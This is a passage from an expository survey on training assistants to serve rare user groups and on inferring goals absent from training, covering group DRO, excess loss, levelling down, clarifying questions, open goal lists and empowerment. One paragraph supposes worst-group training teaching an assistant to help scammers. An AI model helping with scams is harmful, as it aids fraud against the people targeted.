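A group can have a high loss because nothing in the data predicts what its members want. The annotators may have clicked at random, or a label may cover equal numbers of people with opposite wishes. The best prediction is then 50% for each response, with a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and training cannot lower it further.

Suppose the common group has a loss of 0.30, which training could reduce to 0.10. If the losses stay the same and the step size is 0.1, group DRO gives the noisy group 98% of the weight after 100 rounds. The worst-group loss is 0.69 whether the common group's loss is 0.10 or 0.60, so the objective has the same value for an assistant that serves the common group well as for one that does little better than guess.

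Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss, $L_g^*$:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \big(L_g(\theta) - L_g^*\big).$$

The difference is the group's *excess loss*, which is regret measured on the loss scale. Here it is 0 for the noisy group and 0.20 for the common group, so the weight moves to the common group, which can still improve.

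In their example, a model has to predict a number for two groups and can answer only 0.3 or 0.6. The right answer is always 0.1 in one group. In the other it is 0 or 1, with equal probability. These are the squared losses:

| Model's answer | Loss, predictable group | Loss, coin-flip group | Worst loss | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

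Worst-group training chooses 0.6, which gains 0.03 for the coin-flip group and costs the predictable group 0.21. Training on excess loss chooses 0.3.

Simulations in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) show the same pattern. As some groups became noisier, group DRO moved towards them and its worst-case regret rose substantially. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) shows that, with squared error and unlimited data, minimising the largest regret gives the same model as removing the noise from every group and then minimising the worst error. Using regret need not make optimisation much slower. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) proves that the error can still shrink at roughly the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate, where $T$ is the number of steps.

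Excess loss can also lead to a bad choice. In a case much like one Agarwal and Zhang describe, one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two groups, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. The second model seems clearly better. But if a third model has losses of 0 and 1, the excess losses are 0.50 and 0.50 for the first model and 0.51 and 0 for the second. The rule then picks the first model because its largest excess loss is smaller. It compares the first group's loss with a loss of 0, which the developer could reach only by failing the second group.

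Nobody knows $L_g^*$ in advance. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, estimate it for groups of patients who have had different medical tests. For each group, they:

1. Set aside part of the data.
2. Use cross-validation on the rest to choose a type of model, then train it.
3. Measure its loss on the part they set aside.
4. Repeat with other parts set aside, average the losses and subtract a margin for uncertainty.

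Subtracting the margin lowers the risk of an estimate that is too high, which would hide a group's excess loss and leave the group with too little weight. With five parts at each level and three types of model, the procedure takes 80 training runs per group. That takes little compute for a small medical model but is impractical for a large language model, unless the developer makes the estimates with a much smaller one.

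The method worked well when groups were large and had different achievable losses. On a national health survey of 17,005 adults, with different features assigned to each group, its worst-group excess loss was 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for the other methods. In a similar test on 920 patients from four hospitals, it did worse than the others, at 0.219 compared with 0.178 to 0.201. Konti and colleagues think unreliable estimates are partly to blame. For a Swiss group of 123 patients, the margin cut the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, leaving almost nothing to subtract. The repair is least reliable for the groups that most need protection, because a rare goal may have far fewer than 123 examples.

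### When common users lose

With fixed data and a fixed model, helping one group may require doing worse for another. *Levelling down* is more wasteful because it closes a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. A developer can make the system more cautious with Black patients until the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the developer can close it only by making the system miss more cancers in white patients.

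They attribute this to how developers choose models. A rule that requires equal detection rates doesn't set how high the rates should be, so developers pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases. Developers therefore usually lose the least accuracy if they close the gap by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

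Worst-group training gives a model no reason to make the better-served group worse off, because doing so never lowers the worst loss. A penalty on the gap between groups does create such a reason. For example, the method from Zheng and colleagues subtracts $\beta$ times the variance between two groups' average rewards from the overall average. If equal-sized groups average 8 and 4 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the objective is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. Lowering the better group's average to 7 raises the objective to 5.5 − 0.5 × 2.25, or about 4.4, although neither group is better off.

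Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, measured the effect on CelebA's celebrity portraits, with men and women as the groups. Every existing fairness method they tested, including oversampling, lowered accuracy for both groups. Because large networks fit nearly every training image, there is little or no gap for these methods to correct during training. The gap appears on new images, and a method can shrink it by making the model worse in general. (Balanced sampling helped in the earlier CelebA results from Sagawa and colleagues, but their groups combined gender with hair color, which separated out the rare blond men.)

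Zietlow and colleagues instead generated new, varied images for whichever group was doing worst. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over 32 attributes:

| | Average, before and after | Worst group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women, 10,000 images | 89.41 → 89.57 | 85.68 → 85.93 |
| Gender and attribute, 10,000 images | 85.65 → 84.91 | 62.16 → 64.36 |
| Gender and attribute, 160,000 images | 87.37 → 85.77 | 61.74 → 68.06 |

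In the first row, both figures rose slightly, but the gap between men's and women's true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who judged the model by that gap would have rejected an improvement. The last row shows a real trade-off, since the worst group gained 6.3 points but the average lost 1.6.

Some methods for learning preferences have avoided the trade-off between serving minorities and serving majorities. Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They measured *distortion*, the value a group would get from its best fixed choice (or mix of choices) divided by the value it actually gets. GLHF lowered distortion in every group they evaluated. Distortion in the worst group was 1.08 with GLHF, compared with 1.28 with a method that gives everyone the same mix. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports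 that learning rewards separately for each group narrowed the gaps between groups and improved accuracy across them in a controlled experiment. PAFO also helped the minority without making the majority worse off.

Like group labels in the prompt, these methods could all treat users differently, so one group could gain without another losing.

### Mixing the average and the worst case

A developer can limit these losses by training on both objectives. The version from Ramesh and colleagues is

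$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g,$$

where the $\mu_g$ are fixed group weights that sum to 1, and $\chi$ runs from 0 (only the average) to 1 (only the worst group). Each group always keeps at least $(1-\chi)\mu_g$ of the weight, however badly another group is doing. Take the 990 common and 10 rare examples, with $\chi = 0.2$ and the natural shares as $\mu_g$. The rare goal can then have at most 20.8% of the weight, so the effective sample stays above 200. Pure group DRO could reduce it to 10. The same limit keeps a noisy group from taking over.

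Even a small $\chi$ can change which assistant a developer prefers. Assistant A from the first section scored 90 on the common goal and 20 on the rare one, and Assistant B scored 84 and 60. If 95% of users have the common goal, B scores higher under the same mixture once $\chi$ exceeds 0.085. At that threshold, the mixture is equivalent to counting each person with the rare goal 2.85 times. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

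Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer a floor, which requires a minimum level of performance for every group. With a floor of 50, the developer has to choose B, while with a floor of 15, the developer can choose A. Unlike a rule that equalises the groups, a floor gives nobody a reason to make performance worse for the better-served group. But the floor must be achievable, so in that example it could be no higher than 65, the most any assistant could score on the rare goal.

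### Who counts as a group

A worst-group rule protects any group the developer names. Suppose an assistant refuses 95% of requests for help with scams and is scored on how often users get what they asked for. If scammers count as a group, they are probably the worst-off one, and training will teach the assistant to help them. Leaving out the group labels doesn't solve this, because methods that search for high losses will still find the refused requests.

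The developer can avoid the problem by scoring a proper refusal as a success. But someone then has to decide which goals are harmful, and an unusual but innocent goal loses all protection if it is mistakenly judged harmful. This can happen, for example, when a hobbyist asks how to pick a lock in the same words a burglar would use.

People can also exploit a worst-group rule by exaggerating. Suppose 90 people want answers of 100 words, 10 people want 300, and everyone has to get the same length. If the loss is the squared distance from what people say they want, worst-group training produces answers of 200 words. If the ten claim to want 500, it produces 300, which is what they really want. The same exaggeration would raise the length under average-case training only from 120 words to 140. If the loss were absolute distance, average-case training would produce the median, 100 words, whatever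 the ten claimed.

Equal weights are also vulnerable to groups splitting. If one of two equally weighted groups splits in two, its members' combined weight rises from half to two thirds. Splitting a group of similar people has no such effect under a worst-group rule.

A group label also protects people less when they share the label but not the goal. Even with unlimited data, GLHF's general guarantee allows a distortion of

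$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta + 1}{e^\beta - 1},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. If $\beta = 4$, people choose the best possible response over the worst 98% of the time, but the guarantee still allows a group to get only about half the value of its best fixed choice. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite, and the assistant is free to give it to them, the distortion approaches 1.

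### How much the worst off should count

The case for the average is that it treats everyone's gains alike. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the users would expect the highest score from the assistant with the highest average. The economist John Harsanyi defended average utility on similar grounds. But many small gains can outweigh a few large losses in an average. Choosing Assistant A over B raises the average by giving 95 people 6 more points each, even though it takes 40 points from each of the other five.

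*Maximin* is the rule of choosing whatever is best for the worst off. Its defenders can point out that those five people did nothing to deserve worse service, and that each loses far more under A than anyone loses under B. The strongest objection is that it requires accepting any loss to the better off for any gain to the worst off, even lowering the common goal's score from 84 to 62 to raise the rare goal's from 60 to 61. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the idea famous, meant it for the basic institutions of society, not for every decision.

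*Prioritarianism* lies between the two. It gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, but large enough gains for others can still outweigh them. This avoids both extreme results, and unlike strict equality it gives no credit for levelling down. Its main difficulty is that the theory doesn't specify how much extra weight to give. If a point for a person with the rare goal counts twice, A is still the better assistant, but if it counts three times, B is. Which assistant is better also depends on whether a point means the same thing to different people.

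For everyday errands, giving rare goals limited extra weight still seems the most sensible default. A developer can publish the weight and test how much the choice of assistant depends on it, and capping the weight limits the harm from noisy labels and exaggerated complaints. A floor is easier to justify when a failure could be dangerous, such as when someone with a peanut allergy asks for a recipe.

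## Goals that never appear in training

Weights and floors can protect a rare goal only if the training data contain at least one example of it. Suppose the aquarium gives free tickets to carers who accompany a disabled visitor, and nobody in the ticket agent's training ever wanted one. Multiplying the loss on carers' requests by a million adds nothing, because there are no such requests. Inverse-frequency weights aren't even defined here, since they divide by the number of examples in the group. Resampling has no carer to draw, and group DRO has no loss to measure. (A program that edits old practice situations might create a carer by chance, but a developer can't rely on that.)

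Inference has the same limit. Bayes' rule only multiplies the prior, so a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the person does, as with the traveller who likes to leave around midday. A goal with a tiny but nonzero prior can still be inferred. If the prior is one in a million, and each action is three times as likely under the rare goal as under the common one, the rare goal becomes the better guess after 13 actions.

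Trained models seldom give a goal a prior of exactly zero. AssistanceZero could help with unseen houses because their features had appeared in training. A language model's pretraining data probably mentions carers' tickets, even if the model was never trained to buy one. Priors of exactly zero occur mainly in assistants that choose from a fixed list of goals written by a developer.

One precaution is to add "something else" to the assistant's list of possible goals. Suppose this entry starts with a probability of 1% and treats ten possible actions as equally likely, while every listed goal gives each action the person takes a probability of only 2%. Each action then multiplies the odds of "something else" by five, so they rise from 1:99 to 125:99 after three actions. The assistant then has good reason to think its list is wrong, but it still doesn't know what the person wants. It can ask,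 add goals to the list, or help in a way that doesn't depend on the goal.

### Asking the person

A user's answer can reveal a goal that the agent hadn't considered, as long as the question allows for it. If an agent booking tickets asks "Resident or visitor?", a carer who lives nearby will truthfully answer "resident" and pay for a ticket that should be free. Asking "Is anyone coming to help someone else?" would reveal that the user is a carer.

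*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models can recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but otherwise usually answer it without asking for clarification. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This is a concern for agents because they often look things up before they act.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models find out what a person wants. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden.) A language model first rewrites fully specified tasks from shopping, office work and programming as vague requests. For example, a person who wants a particular toy excavator starts with "I need something to keep him busy". A simulated user who knows the full task then answers the assistant's questions for up to 15 turns. Finally,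 the assistant ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct.

On the vaguest requests, 14 models ranked the correct task first an average of 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in office work and 32% in programming, compared with 7% for random guessing. All 14 scored between 81% and 88% on the fully specified version of the shopping requests, so a lack of shopping skill doesn't explain the poor result there. Many models stopped asking questions too early, and the GPT-5.4 models typically went ahead after one or two turns. All the models ran with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible, so an assistant that reasons before it replies may do better.

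Fifty people also played the assistant, working from less vague requests for five products. They identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. With so few products and people, the lead over the best model could be chance. The lead over the median model is more convincing, and people's better questions help explain it. When the models read the conversations that the human assistants had held, their median accuracy rose to 49.5%, so they could interpret useful answers once someone else had asked the right questions.

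Even this test is easier than serving an unlisted goal, because the correct task was always among the 15 candidates. Results also varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. Half of the models identified the right dog treats every time, but only one ever identified the right travel mug.

Practice can improve a model's questions. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, started from very detailed descriptions of photographs. They removed up to 15 details from each and had a model turn the rest into a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who had the full description but gave only the details it asked for. It then wrote its own description of the picture and received the reward

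$$u = \frac{\text{number of removed details in the assistant's description}}{\text{number of removed details}}.$$

On 78 new photographs, with a patient user and one question per removed detail, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the details and the untrained one recovered 28%. Without questions, they recovered 14% and 15% respectively, so the improvement came from asking questions rather than from better guessing.

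The skill carried over to real people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants looked at photographs, described them and answered questions for as long as they liked. The trained assistant's final descriptions and pictures were closer to the photographs than the untrained assistant's, even though people answered fewer questions per round (an average of 2.8, compared with 4.9).

This is encouraging for goals that are missing from training, because the assistant learned how to find missing information rather than a list of what people want. However, the missing details were ordinary features of photographs. When the trained assistant could choose how many questions to ask, it also tended to stop too soon, and it recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when it had to ask one question per missing detail.

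Asking doesn't always help. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave models planning puzzles in which a robot knew only some of a person's goals. The models also saw the plan that the person expected the robot to follow, and had to name all of the person's goals. None asked a question unless the prompt told them to. When it did, another language model that knew the goals played the person and answered. The table shows how often two models named every goal without adding any wrong ones, in percent:

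| Puzzle | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Childsnack | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Driverlog | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Satellite | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Asking questions helped Gemma a great deal on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, but made Qwen worse on four of the five puzzles. One reason is that both models became more likely to add goals the person didn't have. Qwen did this in about 11% of its answers without questions and 36% with them. The simulated person who answered the questions was also unreliable, sometimes listing the goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes making false statements. The results therefore reflect these bad answers as much as the value of asking.

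An assistant also has to decide what to ask about. People often leave out what they expect to happen anyway. Someone used to booking by phone may assume that staff will ask about wheelchair access, so they don't mention it to an agent that books online. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) looks for such assumptions in the structure of the task. Its method finds bottlenecks, which are states that a plan has to pass through, and treats them as possible unstated subgoals. It then asks the smallest number of questions needed to find a policy guaranteed to achieve what the person wants. The possible subgoals come from the task itself, so they don't need to have appeared in training, but the method can miss a wish unrelated to any bottleneck.

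### Adding goals to the list

In shared autonomy, help based on a fixed list of goals can be worse than no help. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), 18 people controlled a robot arm with a joystick. In one task, the target stood behind two other objects, and the standard goal-based program knew only about the two objects in front. People took longer and used the joystick more with this program than without help. They rated their frustration 5.3 out of 7 with the program, compared with 1.6 when they steered alone, and nobody preferred the program.

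Its confidence in a goal $g$ was

$$c(g) = 0.3\,(u_h \cdot u_g) + 0.7\,e^{-d(g)},$$

where $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_g$ is the direction to the goal and $d(g)$ is the distance to it. Right beside a listed object, closeness alone contributes almost 0.7, and steering directly away subtracts only 0.3. To reach the target, people had to pass between the two listed objects, so the program kept pulling the arm back towards one or the other. It could take up to 80% of the control.

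Belsare and colleagues designed this task to be easy to do by hand but hard for the program. In another task, the listed locations became outdated as a helper put more bottles on the table, but the program still saved people a lot of time. An incorrect list is therefore most harmful when the true goal is missing from it and is close to a listed one.

Their own program builds its list from a camera on the robot's hand and treats every object it detects as a possible goal. It beat the fixed-list program on the task whose target was missing from the fixed list. When the fixed list was complete, its time was within about 10% of the fixed-list program's. The robot can use the camera to identify what the person might pick up, but not what they want to do with it.

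*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* adds goals such as "open the oven" with a *particle filter*, a method that keeps a set of weighted guesses and replaces them as new evidence arrives. The system repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and of past goals, and proposes what the person might want next.
2. The program raises the weight of goals that fit the person's joystick movements.
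3. If one goal's weight exceeds 0.8, the program helps with it but supplies only a tenth of the combined command.
4. If the movements fit none of the goals, the program returns full control to the person and passes this information to the language model for its next proposals.

The second step multiplies weights, so it cannot add a goal whose weight starts at zero. New goals enter only through the language model's proposals.

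Twelve people tried the system in three household scenes, all without giving it a list of their goals. In two scenes, the researchers gave it a library of suitable movements. In those two scenes, it succeeded more often and took less time than CASPER, an earlier system that also infers goals with a foundation model but settles on a single guess and carries out the whole step itself. CASPER often guessed wrong, and people had to override it.

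The third scene had no prepared movements. On the first attempt, people had to steer through the whole task, and the system then wrote code for the movements based on what they had done. By the third attempt, everyone succeeded. Some of this improvement may be due to practice, because people repeated the scene only with this system. Success rates and completion times were similar to those for steering unaided, but people spent less time operating the joystick with the new system. Eleven of the twelve preferred the new system.

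These goals were new to the robot but ordinary for a kitchen, and the system has a weakness with unusual ones. It stops collecting proposals when

$$1 - \frac{f_1}{n} \ge 0.95,$$

where $n$ is the number of proposals and $f_1$ is the number of goals that the language model has proposed exactly once. With 40 proposals and two such goals, it stops and drops both. If the language model suggests a goal 1% of the time, the chance that the goal appears at least twice in 40 proposals is only about 6%. The list is open in principle, but someone with an unusual goal may still have to do most of the work by hand.

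A person can add a goal to those an assistant considers by mentioning it in conversation. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to goals that change as people talk. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "don't buy dairy". After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest.

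In one version, the language model compares pairs of goal sets and judges which is more likely given the conversation. The program keeps a win score $\alpha$ and a loss score $\beta$ for each set. Both start at 1, and a clear win or loss adds 2 to the matching score. The program acts on a set when $\alpha/(\alpha + \beta)$ reaches 0.85 and the uncertainty is low. Three clear wins and no losses are enough, since they give $7/8 = 0.875$. A goal set can go from unknown to accepted within one conversation, even if it is rare among other users.

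Human raters gave this goal-tracking version's shopping carts 75 out of 100, compared with 65 when the same model worked from the conversation without tracking goals. For a simulated household robot, the scores were 63 and 44. A language model played all the shoppers, including one who wanted a gluten-free lava cake and one who wanted a vegan carrot cake. It worked from written profiles that stated the shoppers' wishes clearly, which real people may not do.

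### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant can also help by making more outcomes possible and leaving the choice to the person. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, base this kind of help on *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. The empowerment of a state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s),$$

where $A$ is a sequence of $T$ actions and $S_T$ is the state in which it ends. $I$ is *mutual information*, which measures how much the actions reveal about the final state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random.

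When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone boxed in on all sides can only stay put, so their empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$. If moving a box lets them reach three other squares, their empowerment rises to $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The assistant receives a reward for increasing the person's empowerment, in addition to any general reward, such as one for avoiding collisions. It doesn't need a list of goals.

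Du and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a simulated person was surrounded by four blocks too heavy to move. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. These are the results over 100 trials:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Mean steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two options, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
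| Infers the goal from two wrong options | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was best with a short, correct list. It failed when the assistant put a block on the square that the person wanted to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal. The assistant that increased empowerment took more steps but didn't get stuck in this way. (The averages leave out failed trials, which makes inference look faster than it was.)

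When the person started in a corner with two blocks around them, inference with a wrong or very long list still succeeded in at least 90% of trials. The advantage of empowerment therefore depends on how easily an assistant that guesses wrong can block the person's way.

In a second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. A program that couldn't see the flags helped with the controls. Calculating true empowerment would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues rewarded the program for reaching states from which random actions led to widely varying positions. This raised successful landings from 17% to 33%, mainly because the program kept the craft steadier.

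But landing also ends the game and removes every other option. Giving the empowerment reward too much weight made the program hover and prevent people from landing. A ticket agent with the same flaw would leave the ticket in the basket indefinitely. Some people also want fewer options. If someone asked an assistant to block gambling sites, an assistant that tried to maximise that person's options would work against them.

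Language also makes empowerment harder to measure. Almost any sentence a person types leads to a different conversation, but most of these differences don't matter to them. A person who wants a recommendation may be worse off with a list of twelve kinds of ticket than with one, even though the list gives them more options. A language-model assistant would have to count only the options the person might value, which brings back some of the guessing that empowerment was meant to avoid.

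A more limited use of the idea seems practical. An agent that isn't sure what the person needs can buy a refundable ticket if it costs little more. Du and colleagues also suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. In their grid, switching to empowerment would have freed the people who were stuck by moving the block off their goal.

### What each approach requires of the person

People have to stop to answer questions, but good questions can save time overall. In the photograph study, rounds averaged 440 seconds with the trained assistant and 534 with the untrained one. The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but people exchanged more words with it (267 compared with 195) because both the questions and the answers were longer.

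Keeping an open list can mean longer waits. With the version that compares goal sets, the grocery runs took 5.6 minutes instead of 3.9, and the household robot's runs took 13.9 minutes instead of 4.1. In shared autonomy, people provide evidence by doing the task, so they don't have to explain anything, but they have to do most of the work the first time. Empowerment requires no explanation either, which suits someone with a private goal, but the person still has to steer the lander or walk to the goal.

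Some people don't want help even when it works. Three of the 18 people in the study by Belsare and colleagues preferred to steer alone in every task, including the one where the program had a complete list of goals. An option to switch off the help would serve them better than a more accurate guess of their goals.

The approaches also differ in how clearly people must know what they want. Participants in the photograph study could look at the target whenever they liked. Dai and colleagues compared their simulated user with real people, and assistants identified the right task about equally often with both. However, those people were describing tasks they had already completed. Someone planning a first visit to the aquarium may not know that carers' tickets exist. An assistant might discover that they need one by asking who is coming, but not by asking which ticket they want.

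The ticket agent can get that question from the aquarium's price list. It can read which tickets are on sale and ask about the circumstances that distinguish them, just as the robot uses its camera to find objects to grasp. The agent has to read one extra page and perhaps ask one extra question, but this works even if no carer has ever used it before. If the person doesn't answer, a refundable booking at least leaves time to correct a mistake.
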